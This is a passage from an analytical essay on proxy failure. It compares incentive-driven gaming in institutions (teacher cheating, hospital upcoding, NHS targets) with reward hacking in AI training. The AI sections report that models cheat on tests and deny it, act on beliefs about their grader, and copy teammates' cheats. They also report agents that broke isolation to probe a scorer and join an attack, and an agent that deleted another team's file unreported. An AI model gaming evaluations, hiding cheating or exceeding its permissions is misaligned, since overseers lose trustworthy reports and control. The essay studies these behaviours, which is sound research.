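John and colleagues accept that human intentions play a key role in social cases, but point out that proxies fail in machine learning without such intentions. They conclude that the failure comes from optimizing a proxy at all.

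The simulated labs are good evidence for the premise that the effect can occur without intention, since they reach a bad result with honest researchers who never adjust their methods. But it doesn't follow that intention makes no difference where it is present. Arson and faulty wiring can both burn down a house, but they are different causes and need different remedies.

A person who plans imagines several actions and picks the one with the best predicted score, while the other processes need actual scores. That difference affects how fast the processes can work, what traces they leave and how a regulator can stop them. Bartlett objects to stretching the word "selection" to cover planning, but the difference remains even if we use the word that way.

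| | Selection | Reinforcement | Deliberate response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest start | Once the regulator has scored and chosen | Once some behavior has earned a reward | Once the agent expects the rule |
| Typical trace | The average changes but individuals don't | Individuals drift toward what has paid off | Individuals change around an announcement, perhaps secretly |
| Remedy suited to it | Choose partly at random among sound candidates | Stop rewarding the unwanted behavior | Hide the rule, or threaten penalties |

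Speed can only be compared within one system, since best-of-n takes seconds and replacing a generation of scientists takes decades. The difference between selection and gaming is clearer in how each responds to remedies. The 100-point penalty did not preserve careful science in the simulation, where labs could not anticipate it. A real researcher who expected to lose a hundred papers' worth of credit might well be more careful from the start.

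Some remedies work without changing anyone's motives. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens extended the model so that labs need grants to do research. A lottery among labs that met a standard of rigor was effective at reducing false discoveries, especially when journals also published more negative results and improved peer review. The lottery would work even if the labs didn't know about it. If researchers plan ahead, though, the standard becomes another proxy that they might learn to satisfy without doing rigorous work.

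### Telling selection from gaming

An investigator can start by following individuals to find out which process is at work in an institution. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 labs study 100 people at a time and the other 20 study 40, for an average sample of 88. Ten years later the average is 70. If no lab has changed its sample size but the field is now split evenly between the two kinds, selection accounts for the whole decline. If the same 100 labs are still there and have cut their samples, selection accounts for none of the decline.

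The timing of a change within labs can help show whether it came from reinforcement or planning. If labs change after the funder announces a rule but before it has rewarded anyone, they are responding to the rule itself. In a stronger test, the funder could reward every lab for its papers but tell only a random half about the rule. Selection and reinforcement should affect both halves alike, so a difference between them would point to deliberate response, provided the labs don't talk to each other.

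Sincere beliefs are weaker evidence of selection. Smaldino and McElreath observe that researchers' misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely, and that misunderstandings that hurt careers are much rarer. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would wishful thinking.

Transport economists have had a similar dispute about real projects. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that large infrastructure projects tend to cost more and deliver less than forecast, and blamed intentional misrepresentation by the developers. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that unbiased forecasts can produce the same pattern. Governments that choose the projects with the best forecasts will tend to choose those whose costs the forecasters happened to underestimate, as with the reading programs.

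A government could tell the two explanations apart by inviting forecasts as usual and then building a few of the proposed projects, chosen at random. If selection alone caused the overruns, these projects would on average cost what the forecasters predicted. If they also ran over, the forecasts were biased before anyone chose among them, though the forecasters might have been optimistic rather than dishonest. Comparing all appraised projects is a poorer test, because appraisals are expensive and officials usually reserve them for projects that already look promising.

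Some cases involve both gaming and selection, because one person can invent a trick that selection then spreads. Smaldino and McElreath describe an experiment in which researchers posted six fake papers that heavily cited the researchers' own work, and the researchers' citation scores on Google Scholar rose dramatically. Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, describes authors who agree to cite a reviewer's papers in return for acceptance. The first people to make such a deal do so knowingly, but their students may later cite the same papers simply because their lab's introductions have always cited them.

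## Deliberate gaming, and whether reward works like an incentive

Authors who agree to cite a reviewer's papers in return for acceptance know how universities will judge them and act on that knowledge. In economists' standard model of such behavior, an employer (the principal) announces a rule for pay, and a worker (the agent) who knows the rule does whatever best balances pay against effort. The employer chooses the rule likely to produce the behavior it most prefers.

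### Paying for one part of a job

Many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output, although the simplest version of this model implies that they should pay strong bonuses. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that this is because most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part draws attention away from the others. Standardized tests, for example, can measure basic skills but are a poor guide to whether a teacher encourages curiosity or creative thinking.

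Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly spends 20 hours a week on tested skills and 20 on everything else. The two kinds of work compete for the teacher's energy, so each unit of bonus adds an hour of tested work and removes half an hour of the other kind. A bonus of b also costs the teacher b²/2 in extra strain, which the school has to make up in salary. If an hour of tested work is worth 4 to the school and an hour of untested work is worth v, the net gain over a fixed salary is

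(4 − v/2) × b − b²/2,

which is highest when b = 4 − v/2.

| Value of an untested hour (v) | Best bonus | Net gain at the best bonus | Net gain at a bonus of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

The test measures basic skills perfectly in all three rows. A bonus of 4 does harm in the last two because of the work it displaces. If v is above 8, the formula gives a negative bonus, which penalizes high scores. A teacher could avoid that penalty by letting scores fall, so the school should pay no bonus.

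Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the best bonus is

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of another hour of tested and untested work. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of work becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much an hour of one adds to the strain of the other. r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the score. In the example, there is no noise, C₁₂/C₂₂ is 1/2, and the last bracket equals 1, so raising rσ² to 1 would halve the best bonus in each row. If the two kinds of teaching made each other easier, C₁₂ would be negative and the best bonus would be above 4.

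Even a tiny bonus for the part of a job that is easy to measure can do harm. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder doesn't mind how the working hours are divided between speed and these other qualities, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. With any bonus for speed, the builder will then spend every hour on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed price is best in this case, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

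The model includes remedies besides weaker bonuses. A school could have some teachers teach the tested skills under strong incentives and others teach the remaining skills for a fixed salary. An employer can also restrict the activities that compete with unmeasured work.

The model can include cheating, though none of this requires it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave test answers to geography classes in 1989 to improve the teacher's own performance rating. They show that if manipulating the measure wastes resources, the employer faces the same kind of tradeoff, and for a suitable cost of manipulation the best bonus is exactly the same. To an economist, drilling pupils and leaking the answers are both ways to raise a proxy, with different costs.

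### Agents who know more than the measure shows

The economist George Baker studied a different problem, in which the link between a measure and its goal varies between situations and only the agent can tell which situation it is. Suppose a company pays a support worker by the number of calls closed. On half of all days, callers have simple problems, and each unit of effort adds 3 to the measure but only 1 to the company's profit. On the other days, the problems are hard, and each unit of effort adds only 1 to the measure but 3 to profit.

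On average, effort adds 2 to both, so the measure looks fair. But if effort e costs the worker e²/2, a bonus of b leads the worker to put in 3b on easy days and only b on hard ones. The average net gain is 0.5 at a bonus of 1 and 0.9 at a bonus of 0.6, the best the company can do with this measure. If it could pay for profit directly, it would gain 2.5. Weaker incentives are again better, this time without noise or a second task. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that doing the same job on different days is mathematically equivalent to doing several jobs.

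Charles Goodhart returned to his law in work with the economist Christopher Hennessy on prediction rules whose subjects respond to them. A lender might fit a rule to past borrowers who had no reason to disguise their habits, then apply it to new borrowers who do. In their model, people can alter the rule's inputs, but only at a known cost. A statistician can allow for this by judging each possible rule on the behavior it would cause instead of its fit to the old data.

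*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) developed a similar method and tested it on people. Suppose a rule adds β to a borrower's score for each extra phone call, and making m extra calls costs the borrower cm²/2. The borrower will make β/c extra calls. If c is the same for everyone, everyone's calls rise by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. But with β = 5, a borrower with c = 1 makes 5 extra calls and one with c = 10 makes half a call on average, so the number of calls now partly measures how cheaply each borrower can make them.

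A field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya used a smartphone app that paid participants to change particular habits, which showed how hard each was to change. The app then offered them money if a rule classified them as, say, a high earner. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones. When participants learned how the rule worked, standard rules lost an average of 23% of their predictive performance, while rules that accounted for how hard each habit was to change lost only about 8%.

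That loss from disclosure is a sign that people responded deliberately. Björkegren and colleagues also found in simulations that manipulation can improve a prediction when the people a lender is looking for can manipulate the measure more easily than others can.

### Pay changes the terms, training changes the agent

All these models take the agent's preferences as given. The teacher has preferences about work and money before the school announces a bonus, and the bonus changes only what each choice pays. AI developers often describe training in the same terms. When Anthropic introduced its research on models that tamper with their own rewards, it wrote that because reinforcement learning rewards AI models, "misaligned incentives can apply to them, too."

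A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters rather than offering it an incentive, so it changes the system that makes the next choice. A new language model has no preferences about scores that a developer could appeal to, except any it picked up from text. When people later use the trained model, it usually receives no rewards, yet it may still rewrite tests. Economists, by contrast, would expect a teacher to stop leaking answers once the school had abolished both the bonus and the rating.

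This difference affects what "weaker incentives" would mean. Halving a teacher's bonus makes neglecting untested work less attractive, but halving every reward in a training run does not change how behaviors rank by average reward. If the developer also penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty, which keeps the model closer to where it started. A larger penalty and early stopping both limit how much training changes the model, whereas a smaller bonus does not change the teacher's preferences.

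People change too. A teacher who has drilled pupils for ten years may come to think of drilling as good teaching. The economic models leave out this kind of change, but in a language model it is the main effect of reward.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, turned this difference into an argument against a common fear, that a highly capable AI system would care above all about its reward. Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The argument uses a robot that gets a reward, at the press of a button, each time it puts trash in a can. It has four main premises:

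1. A reward acts by adjusting the network. It makes the choices that led to it more likely in similar situations.
2. The adjustment builds on what the system was already responding to. Early in training the robot responds to trash, so training strengthens its habits of finding and moving trash. Nothing in this process requires any thought about reward.
3. By the time the robot understands the button, it already has aims that concern trash. If it pressed the button itself, training would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and collects less trash. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.
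4. Selecting for high reward doesn't ensure that the system wants reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that mainly pursue it.

Turner concludes that reward probably won't be a trained system's main aim, and suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's connotations. Some theorems guarantee a reward-maximizing policy, but Turner answers that they assume a system explores far more than any real one does, to a degree that would require a person to try every addictive drug.

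The first premise describes the algorithms correctly, with one correction. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, but later withdrew this as untrue in general. The second premise is weaker for language models than for the robot. Their pretraining text includes discussion of rewards, tests and graders, so thoughts about the grader may already be present when reinforcement learning starts, and training could then strengthen them. Turner allows for both parts of this reply. The essay describes how an agent that already acts on predicted reward would become more inclined to do so, and Turner acknowledges in it that starting from a pretrained language model changes things in ways not yet analyzed there.

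Varied training also makes the conclusion less secure. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in mazes, sonnets and software, whereas a habit of putting trash in cans earns it only when there is trash. Turner raises this possibility but replies that such training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do each task. That reply works only if doing the task and satisfying the grader always require the same behavior, which they don't when a test is faulty.

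Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the algorithm. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. The writer gwern had argued the opposite for a broad range of algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum. There is least disagreement about systems that plan by searching for the action with the highest predicted reward, since they are built to target reward.

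The evolution example shows only that an inference is invalid. Turner says so, and adds that the selection argument would be too weak even if training produced reward optimizers. The essay therefore gives good grounds for rejecting the claim that trained systems want reward by definition, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular model has come to want it.

Much of what developers call reward hacking is irrelevant to the argument. A coding agent may skip difficult tests because skipping them scored well in training, without any reasoning about who is grading it. Like the trash robot, such an agent is not a reward optimizer in Turner's terms.

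### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards the right thing, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that aims to do the job. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) starts from this problem, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* how researchers at Apollo and OpenAI got around it. They define *reward-seeking* as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and test for it by changing those beliefs.

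The experiment used two copies of a model, each trained on a different set of invented papers, news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while the company's leadership prefers the ordinary way. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies were then given the same programming tasks. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy used the compact form than the second, so rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. Both sets of documents mention both styles, so mere familiarity with a style can't explain a gap in either direction.

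The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the stages, while the model's preferences among the user, the company and a fictional EU regulation stayed fairly stable. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise varied with that belief.

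The researchers checked the method on models whose behavior they already knew. Training one open model to reward hack raised the gap from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less for a second model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly.

This is strong evidence that training by reward can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about how it will be scored. If training had left only a habit of writing compact loops, documents about graders should not have reversed it. The evidence is limited because it comes from unreleased versions of o3, which is now an old model. The definition also leaves open, by design, whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification, so a model could score highly without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

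Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues describe an episode in which a user asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4. The researchers also cite Anthropic's reports on its models. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes. According to the report on Claude Fable 5, the model increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and this can affect its behavior.

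### How agents respond to rules and threats

Announcing a rule to a model that has finished training is closer to an institutional incentive, because the model stays the same. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 attempts audited. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

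That looks like deterrence, and so does the models' shift from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. British banks similarly moved credit into the bill leak when the corset limited their deposits. But the strict instructions were also clearer about what the user wanted, and a model may obey a clear instruction without weighing any penalty. Four models cheated more under the prompts meant to stop them, which neither explanation predicts.

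Concealment is another common sign of gaming in people. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and did not prompt any of them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five cheated, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. The institute treats such rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. A person who denied cheating probably knew it was wrong. A model may deny it for the same reason, or because training rewarded reports that sounded successful.

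In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a security test found a way to communicate, although they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR read the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, more than stealing answers.

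The agents could already produce correct answers by illegitimate means, but they held back because they had read a description of the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. They spent days preparing for this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented. They acted like the banks that prepared for the corset's return, and their preparation is hard to explain as mere repetition of behavior that had scored well.

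Other behavior fits the economic model less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a worker who cared only about a personal bonus would not do. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so the case may be weak evidence about ordinary work. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a model's stated reasons don't always match what drives its actions.

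Imitation can also look like a response to incentives. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. An economist would expect both results, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. An agent responding only to acceptance should have tried something else after a rejection.

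Exposure also had a lasting effect. On a new problem with no earlier work to look at, 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. They may have learned what the reviewers would let through, or cheating may have come to seem normal. Institutions have both problems too, but stricter reviewers would help more with the first.

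Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Every model faced the same scenarios, so differences this large must come mostly from the models and how their developers built them. Teachers under the same bonus scheme also differ in honesty, but a ministry can't retrain them all at once, as a developer can retrain a model.

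These rates don't show how often models reason about a grader, because Gray Swan's definition covers both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent may have been careless, or it may have known exactly what would satisfy the request.

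### What learning to hack does to the rest of the model

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests can change in other ways too, which we would not expect if reward were only a kind of payment. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that exploits many different measures may learn to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes an Anthropic experiment that found even wider effects. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to reward hack and then trained it on real coding tasks. When the model learned to hack, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research.

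Describing the hacking as acceptable during training removed these wider effects, even though the model still learned to hack. The reward for hacking was available either way, so it can't explain the difference. The difference makes more sense if training generalizes from what an action meant in context, so that rewarding cheating strengthens rule-breaking only when the cheating is against the rules. The economic models have no term for this effect because they assume that a teacher who leaks answers for a bonus has the same preferences afterwards.

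A model can learn to reward hack without being rewarded for it. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but did not demonstrate it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The models hacked more or less depending on what the texts said. Neither an incentive nor reinforcement of past hacking caused this change, so it is harder to conclude from a model's cheating that its training rewarded cheating.

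### Is it gaming in the institutional sense?

A model can be shaped by a measure during training and later game it. Reinforcement may produce a model with fixed habits, or one that works out how someone will score a new task and acts accordingly. The second kind responds to rules much as a banker does, even though reinforcement produced it. Padding answers because long ones used to score well belongs with the unintended processes. The agents that prepared for a check that didn't exist were gaming by any ordinary standard, whether or not they had experiences or wanted anything in a deeper sense.

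The evidence therefore makes some AI cases look much more like the institutional ones. For instance, keeping an evaluation secret has no effect on reinforcement, but it can matter when a model reads about its evaluation and plans around it. It is unclear how common such planning is, because most counts of cheating record what a model did, and few experiments change what it believes.

It is also unclear whether these models have preferences stable enough for economic theory to predict their behavior. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula requires the cost of each kind of work to stay fixed when the bonus changes. A model may not have fixed costs if its cheating depends on a teammate's example, the wording of a warning, or whether hacking was described as acceptable during training. Kouremetis varied the rules and the threatened penalty together. A better test would keep the instructions the same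 and vary only the size of the stakes, to see whether cheating rises steadily with them.

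## How gaming responds to incentive strength in organizations

Schools and hospitals sometimes go through something close to that test when a reform raises the stakes attached to a score without changing how officials measure it. Researchers then compare gaming before and after the reform. The results vary a good deal, and many of the studies measure only the gaming, so they don't show whether the goal suffered.

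### Cheating teachers in Chicago

Before 1996, teachers and parents in Chicago's public schools mainly used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to track children's progress. The district then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that failed to improve could lose its entire staff. From 1997, pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade.

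Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched answer sheets from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers had altered pupils' answers or supplied them. One sign is a jump in a class's scores that disappears the following year, because pupils don't learn from answers their teacher filled in. Another is an unusual pattern, such as half the class giving identical answers to a run of hard questions. Honest classes sometimes show one of these signs but rarely both. Jacob and Levitt concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

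In 2002 the district let the researchers check the method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that kept teachers from interfering. The classes they most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, twice the district average. On the retest, that gain shrank to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points, and their gain on the retest was 21.1, so the method could distinguish good teaching from cheating.

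To study incentives, Jacob and Levitt used a stricter definition, under which a class had to be in the top 5% on both signs. About 1.1% of results met it, compared with the 0.25% expected if the two signs were unrelated. In classes whose past achievement was one standard deviation below average, the two new policies raised this rate by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, which together roughly equal the average rate. Classes one standard deviation above average, few of which were in schools at risk of probation, showed no significant change. This contrast is better evidence than the rise alone, because a general decline in honesty or exam security would probably have affected both groups.

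The threat was milder in practice than on paper, since the district did not replace the staff of any elementary school in these years and the promotion rule had no direct effect on teachers' pay. Cheating also depended on opportunity. It was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to doctor two different exams, and about 50% more likely where teachers gave the exam to their own pupils.

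None of this shows that pupils learned less. Jacob and Levitt had earlier estimated that cheating accounted for no more than 10% of the rise in scores between 1993 and 1999, according to The Chicago Reporter, a local news outlet. The rest could have come from learning or from drilling for the test. Some of the studies they cite found higher achievement under such policies, while others found that teachers neglected untested subjects, as the multitask model predicts.

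### Hospitals that change the paperwork

Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, pays hospitals a fixed price for each stay, depending on the diagnosis code. In the 1980s many codes came in pairs, with a higher-priced code for patients who had complications or were at least 70 and a lower-priced one for everyone else. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* explains that patients without complications turned out to cost about the same at any age. Medicare therefore dropped the age rule in 1988 and recalculated the prices. On average, prices rose 11% for the higher-priced codes and fell 6% for the lower-priced ones.

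Suppose a pair of codes had been worth $5,000 and $4,000. Changes of that size would make them worth $5,550 and $3,760, so recording a complication would bring in an extra $1,790 instead of $1,000. The cost of treating the patient would stay the same. That makes the reform a good natural experiment, because prices usually change when costs do, and a researcher then can't tell whether hospitals are responding to the price or the cost.

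Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found that hospitals responded to price changes mainly by *upcoding*, or assigning patients to better-paid codes. They favored the codes whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did so most strongly. The working-paper version puts the extra payments at $330–425 million a year. But Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the affected diagnoses or gave them more intensive or better care. The higher prices therefore increased gaming at taxpayers' expense, but apparently left patients no worse off.

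Upcoding can also grow while the incentive stays the same. In 2007 Medicare adopted a system that pays more for patients with more complications. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) studied five states under that system in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*. According to Axios' *Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds* (2024), stays coded at the highest level of intensity rose by 41% between 2011 and 2019, although the study's prediction was 13%. The researchers put the resulting payments at $14.6 billion. That estimate depends on the predicted 13%, but if it is roughly right, hospitals kept getting better at exploiting a rule that had been in place for years, and a measurement in 2008 would have underestimated the eventual response.

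The 2007 reform also produced a result that seems to contradict Dafny's. In *Does Health IT Adoption Lead to Better Information or Worse Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016) tested whether electronic records raise billing where the financial gains are large or where thorough coding is easy. They found no significant effect of financial incentives on billing, but the reported severity of medical patients relative to surgical ones did change in hospitals with electronic records. One way to reconcile the two studies is that the 1988 reform changed only the money, while the 2007 reform also changed how much work the coding took, and the work may have limited billing more than the money did.

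### Taking away the opportunity

Gaming can depend heavily on opportunity, as China's air-pollution readings show. Local officials helped collect the readings, and their superiors judged them partly by the results. Automatic monitors then took over. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose 35% immediately and stayed up.

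The air is unlikely to have become a third dirtier on the day the machines arrived, especially since the date differed from city to city, so the jump measures how far the old readings had understated pollution. Officials presumably wanted low figures as much as before but no longer had the means to produce them.

The false readings probably also did some harm. After the switch, people searched online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests that they had been protecting themselves too little. The figure was used both to judge officials' performance and to warn residents, and gaming made it unreliable for both purposes.

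### When only the reward changes

Laboratory experiments can vary only the amount of money at stake while keeping the opportunity to cheat the same. In a common design, participants roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but a group that reports far more high numbers than chance would produce must include some liars.

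In *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 experiments of this general kind. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if the six possible payments run from $0 to $5, people who report honestly get $2.50 on average, and people who always claim the maximum get $5. A group that gives up three-quarters of that $2.50 difference averages about $3.10. Raising the stakes from a few cents to about $50 made little difference to how much people lied.

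Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments. They list the size of the reward among the factors that affect dishonesty. Their data include other kinds of task, such as games in which one player can mislead another, and some results varied by task. They also found substantial evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results. Pooled experiments usually differ in more than the reward, so a modest effect of reward size could easily appear in one review and not in another.

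In *Incentives and Cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) suggest that fear of exposure can explain why larger rewards so often fail to produce more lies. They compared the usual die-roll task, in which a lie might conceivably be discovered, with one in which participants first think of a number, then roll the die and say whether the two match. Nobody can check a lie about a private thought, and larger prizes led to more lying only in this version. Many people evidently will lie for a large enough prize if they cannot be caught.

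The Kenyan phone experiment involved a milder kind of manipulation. Someone who makes extra calls to pass for a high earner misleads the app, but the calls are real. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, for succeeding. Björkegren and colleagues also found that simple measures, such as average call length, were easier to shift than complex ones, such as how much call length varies.

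In their model, doubling the reward for a habit doubles the change in it. This follows from the assumption that each further change is a bit harder than the last, which excludes people who would refuse any reward or who fear getting caught. Rules based on this assumption withstood manipulation better, but it may fit making phone calls much better than forging exam papers.

### Why the response is flat in some places and steep in others

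A simple rule accounts for much of this variation. A person games a measure if

gain > effort + moral cost + (chance of exposure × penalty).

Suppose that 10 teachers out of 100 would cheat if the gain exceeded 2, another 10 would cheat if it exceeded 6, and the other 80 would not cheat for any realistic reward. If the district raises the gain from 3 to 5, the amount of cheating does not change. Raising it from 5 to 7 doubles the number of cheaters from 10 to 20, and raising it from 7 to 50 has no further effect. A study of only one of these changes could correctly find a flat response or a steep one, but its result would not hold for all three.

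The risk of exposure can also flatten the response to stronger incentives. If people expect larger claims to draw closer scrutiny, the deterrent grows with the gain, and a bigger reward may not necessarily lead more people to cheat. This fits the two versions of the die task. Upcoding may respond to price partly because whether a patient had a complication is often a matter of judgment, so a hospital can favor the higher-paying code without telling a provable lie.

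When a reward depends on meeting a cutoff, we should expect the most gaming from organizations close to it. Suppose an ambulance service must reach 75% of emergencies on time. A service that manages 74% can pass by falsifying the record of one call in every hundred, but one that manages 40% would have to falsify 35. The second service would need far more effort and take a far greater risk for the same reward. A regulator could therefore increase gaming by moving the cutoff, even if the reward stayed the same.

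### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 England's Department of Health began publishing star ratings for National Health Service organizations. The ratings reduced about 50 kinds of target to one score, with most of the emphasis on a few key targets. A poor score brought public embarrassment, and managers could lose their jobs over it. The rest of the United Kingdom had no such system.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes dramatic improvements in reported performance. Ambulance services had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. The target then became a key part of their star ratings, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst service reported nearly 70%. This comes closer than most English evidence to isolating the effect of the incentive, because the target itself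 had not changed. By March 2003 almost no one in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, leaving a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Auditors who spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, found deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood put gaming at between 7% and 33% of organizations in the studies they quote. They think the ratings made gaming more common, which is plausible, but they have no comparable figures from before the ratings. The evidence shows that gaming was widespread under strong incentives, but not how much the incentives increased it.

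Patient surveys offer a rough check on the official figures for emergency departments, where the target was a maximum stay of four hours. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had stayed within that limit, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. Some patients may have misjudged the time, but the gap is still too large to ignore. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported an improvement, though a smaller one than the hospitals claimed.

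Two later studies of emergency departments reached more favorable conclusions. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) looked for gaming and *effort substitution* in every hospital trust in England. They define effort substitution in an earlier version (2007) as reducing effort on whatever the regulator doesn't measure. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) analyzed individual patients' records from when a hospital could be fined for keeping patients too long.

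| | Bevan and Hood | Kelman and Friedman | Gruber and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | Up to 2004 | 2003–2006 | 2011–2013 |
| Evidence | Inspections, audits and surveys | Data from all 155 trusts | 24.7 million visits to 184 departments |
| Incentive | Star ratings, managers' jobs | The four-hour target | $300 per late patient in weeks when the hospital missed its target |
| Gaming | In 7–33% of organizations checked | No evidence | Under 1% of records probably miscoded, but 12% more admissions |
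| Goal | Some patients seriously harmed | No evidence of harm | 14% fewer deaths within 30 days |

The fine was more than twice the average payment of $140 for an emergency patient. Since the target applied everywhere, Gruber and colleagues had no untreated hospitals for comparison, and they had no systematic data on waits from before it began. They instead used the pile-up of departures just before the four-hour deadline. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients leaving well before and well after four hours to estimate how many would have left at each time without a deadline. By this estimate, the target shortened the stays of affected patients by 21 minutes on average, and the stays of those it moved from after the deadline to before it by 59 minutes.

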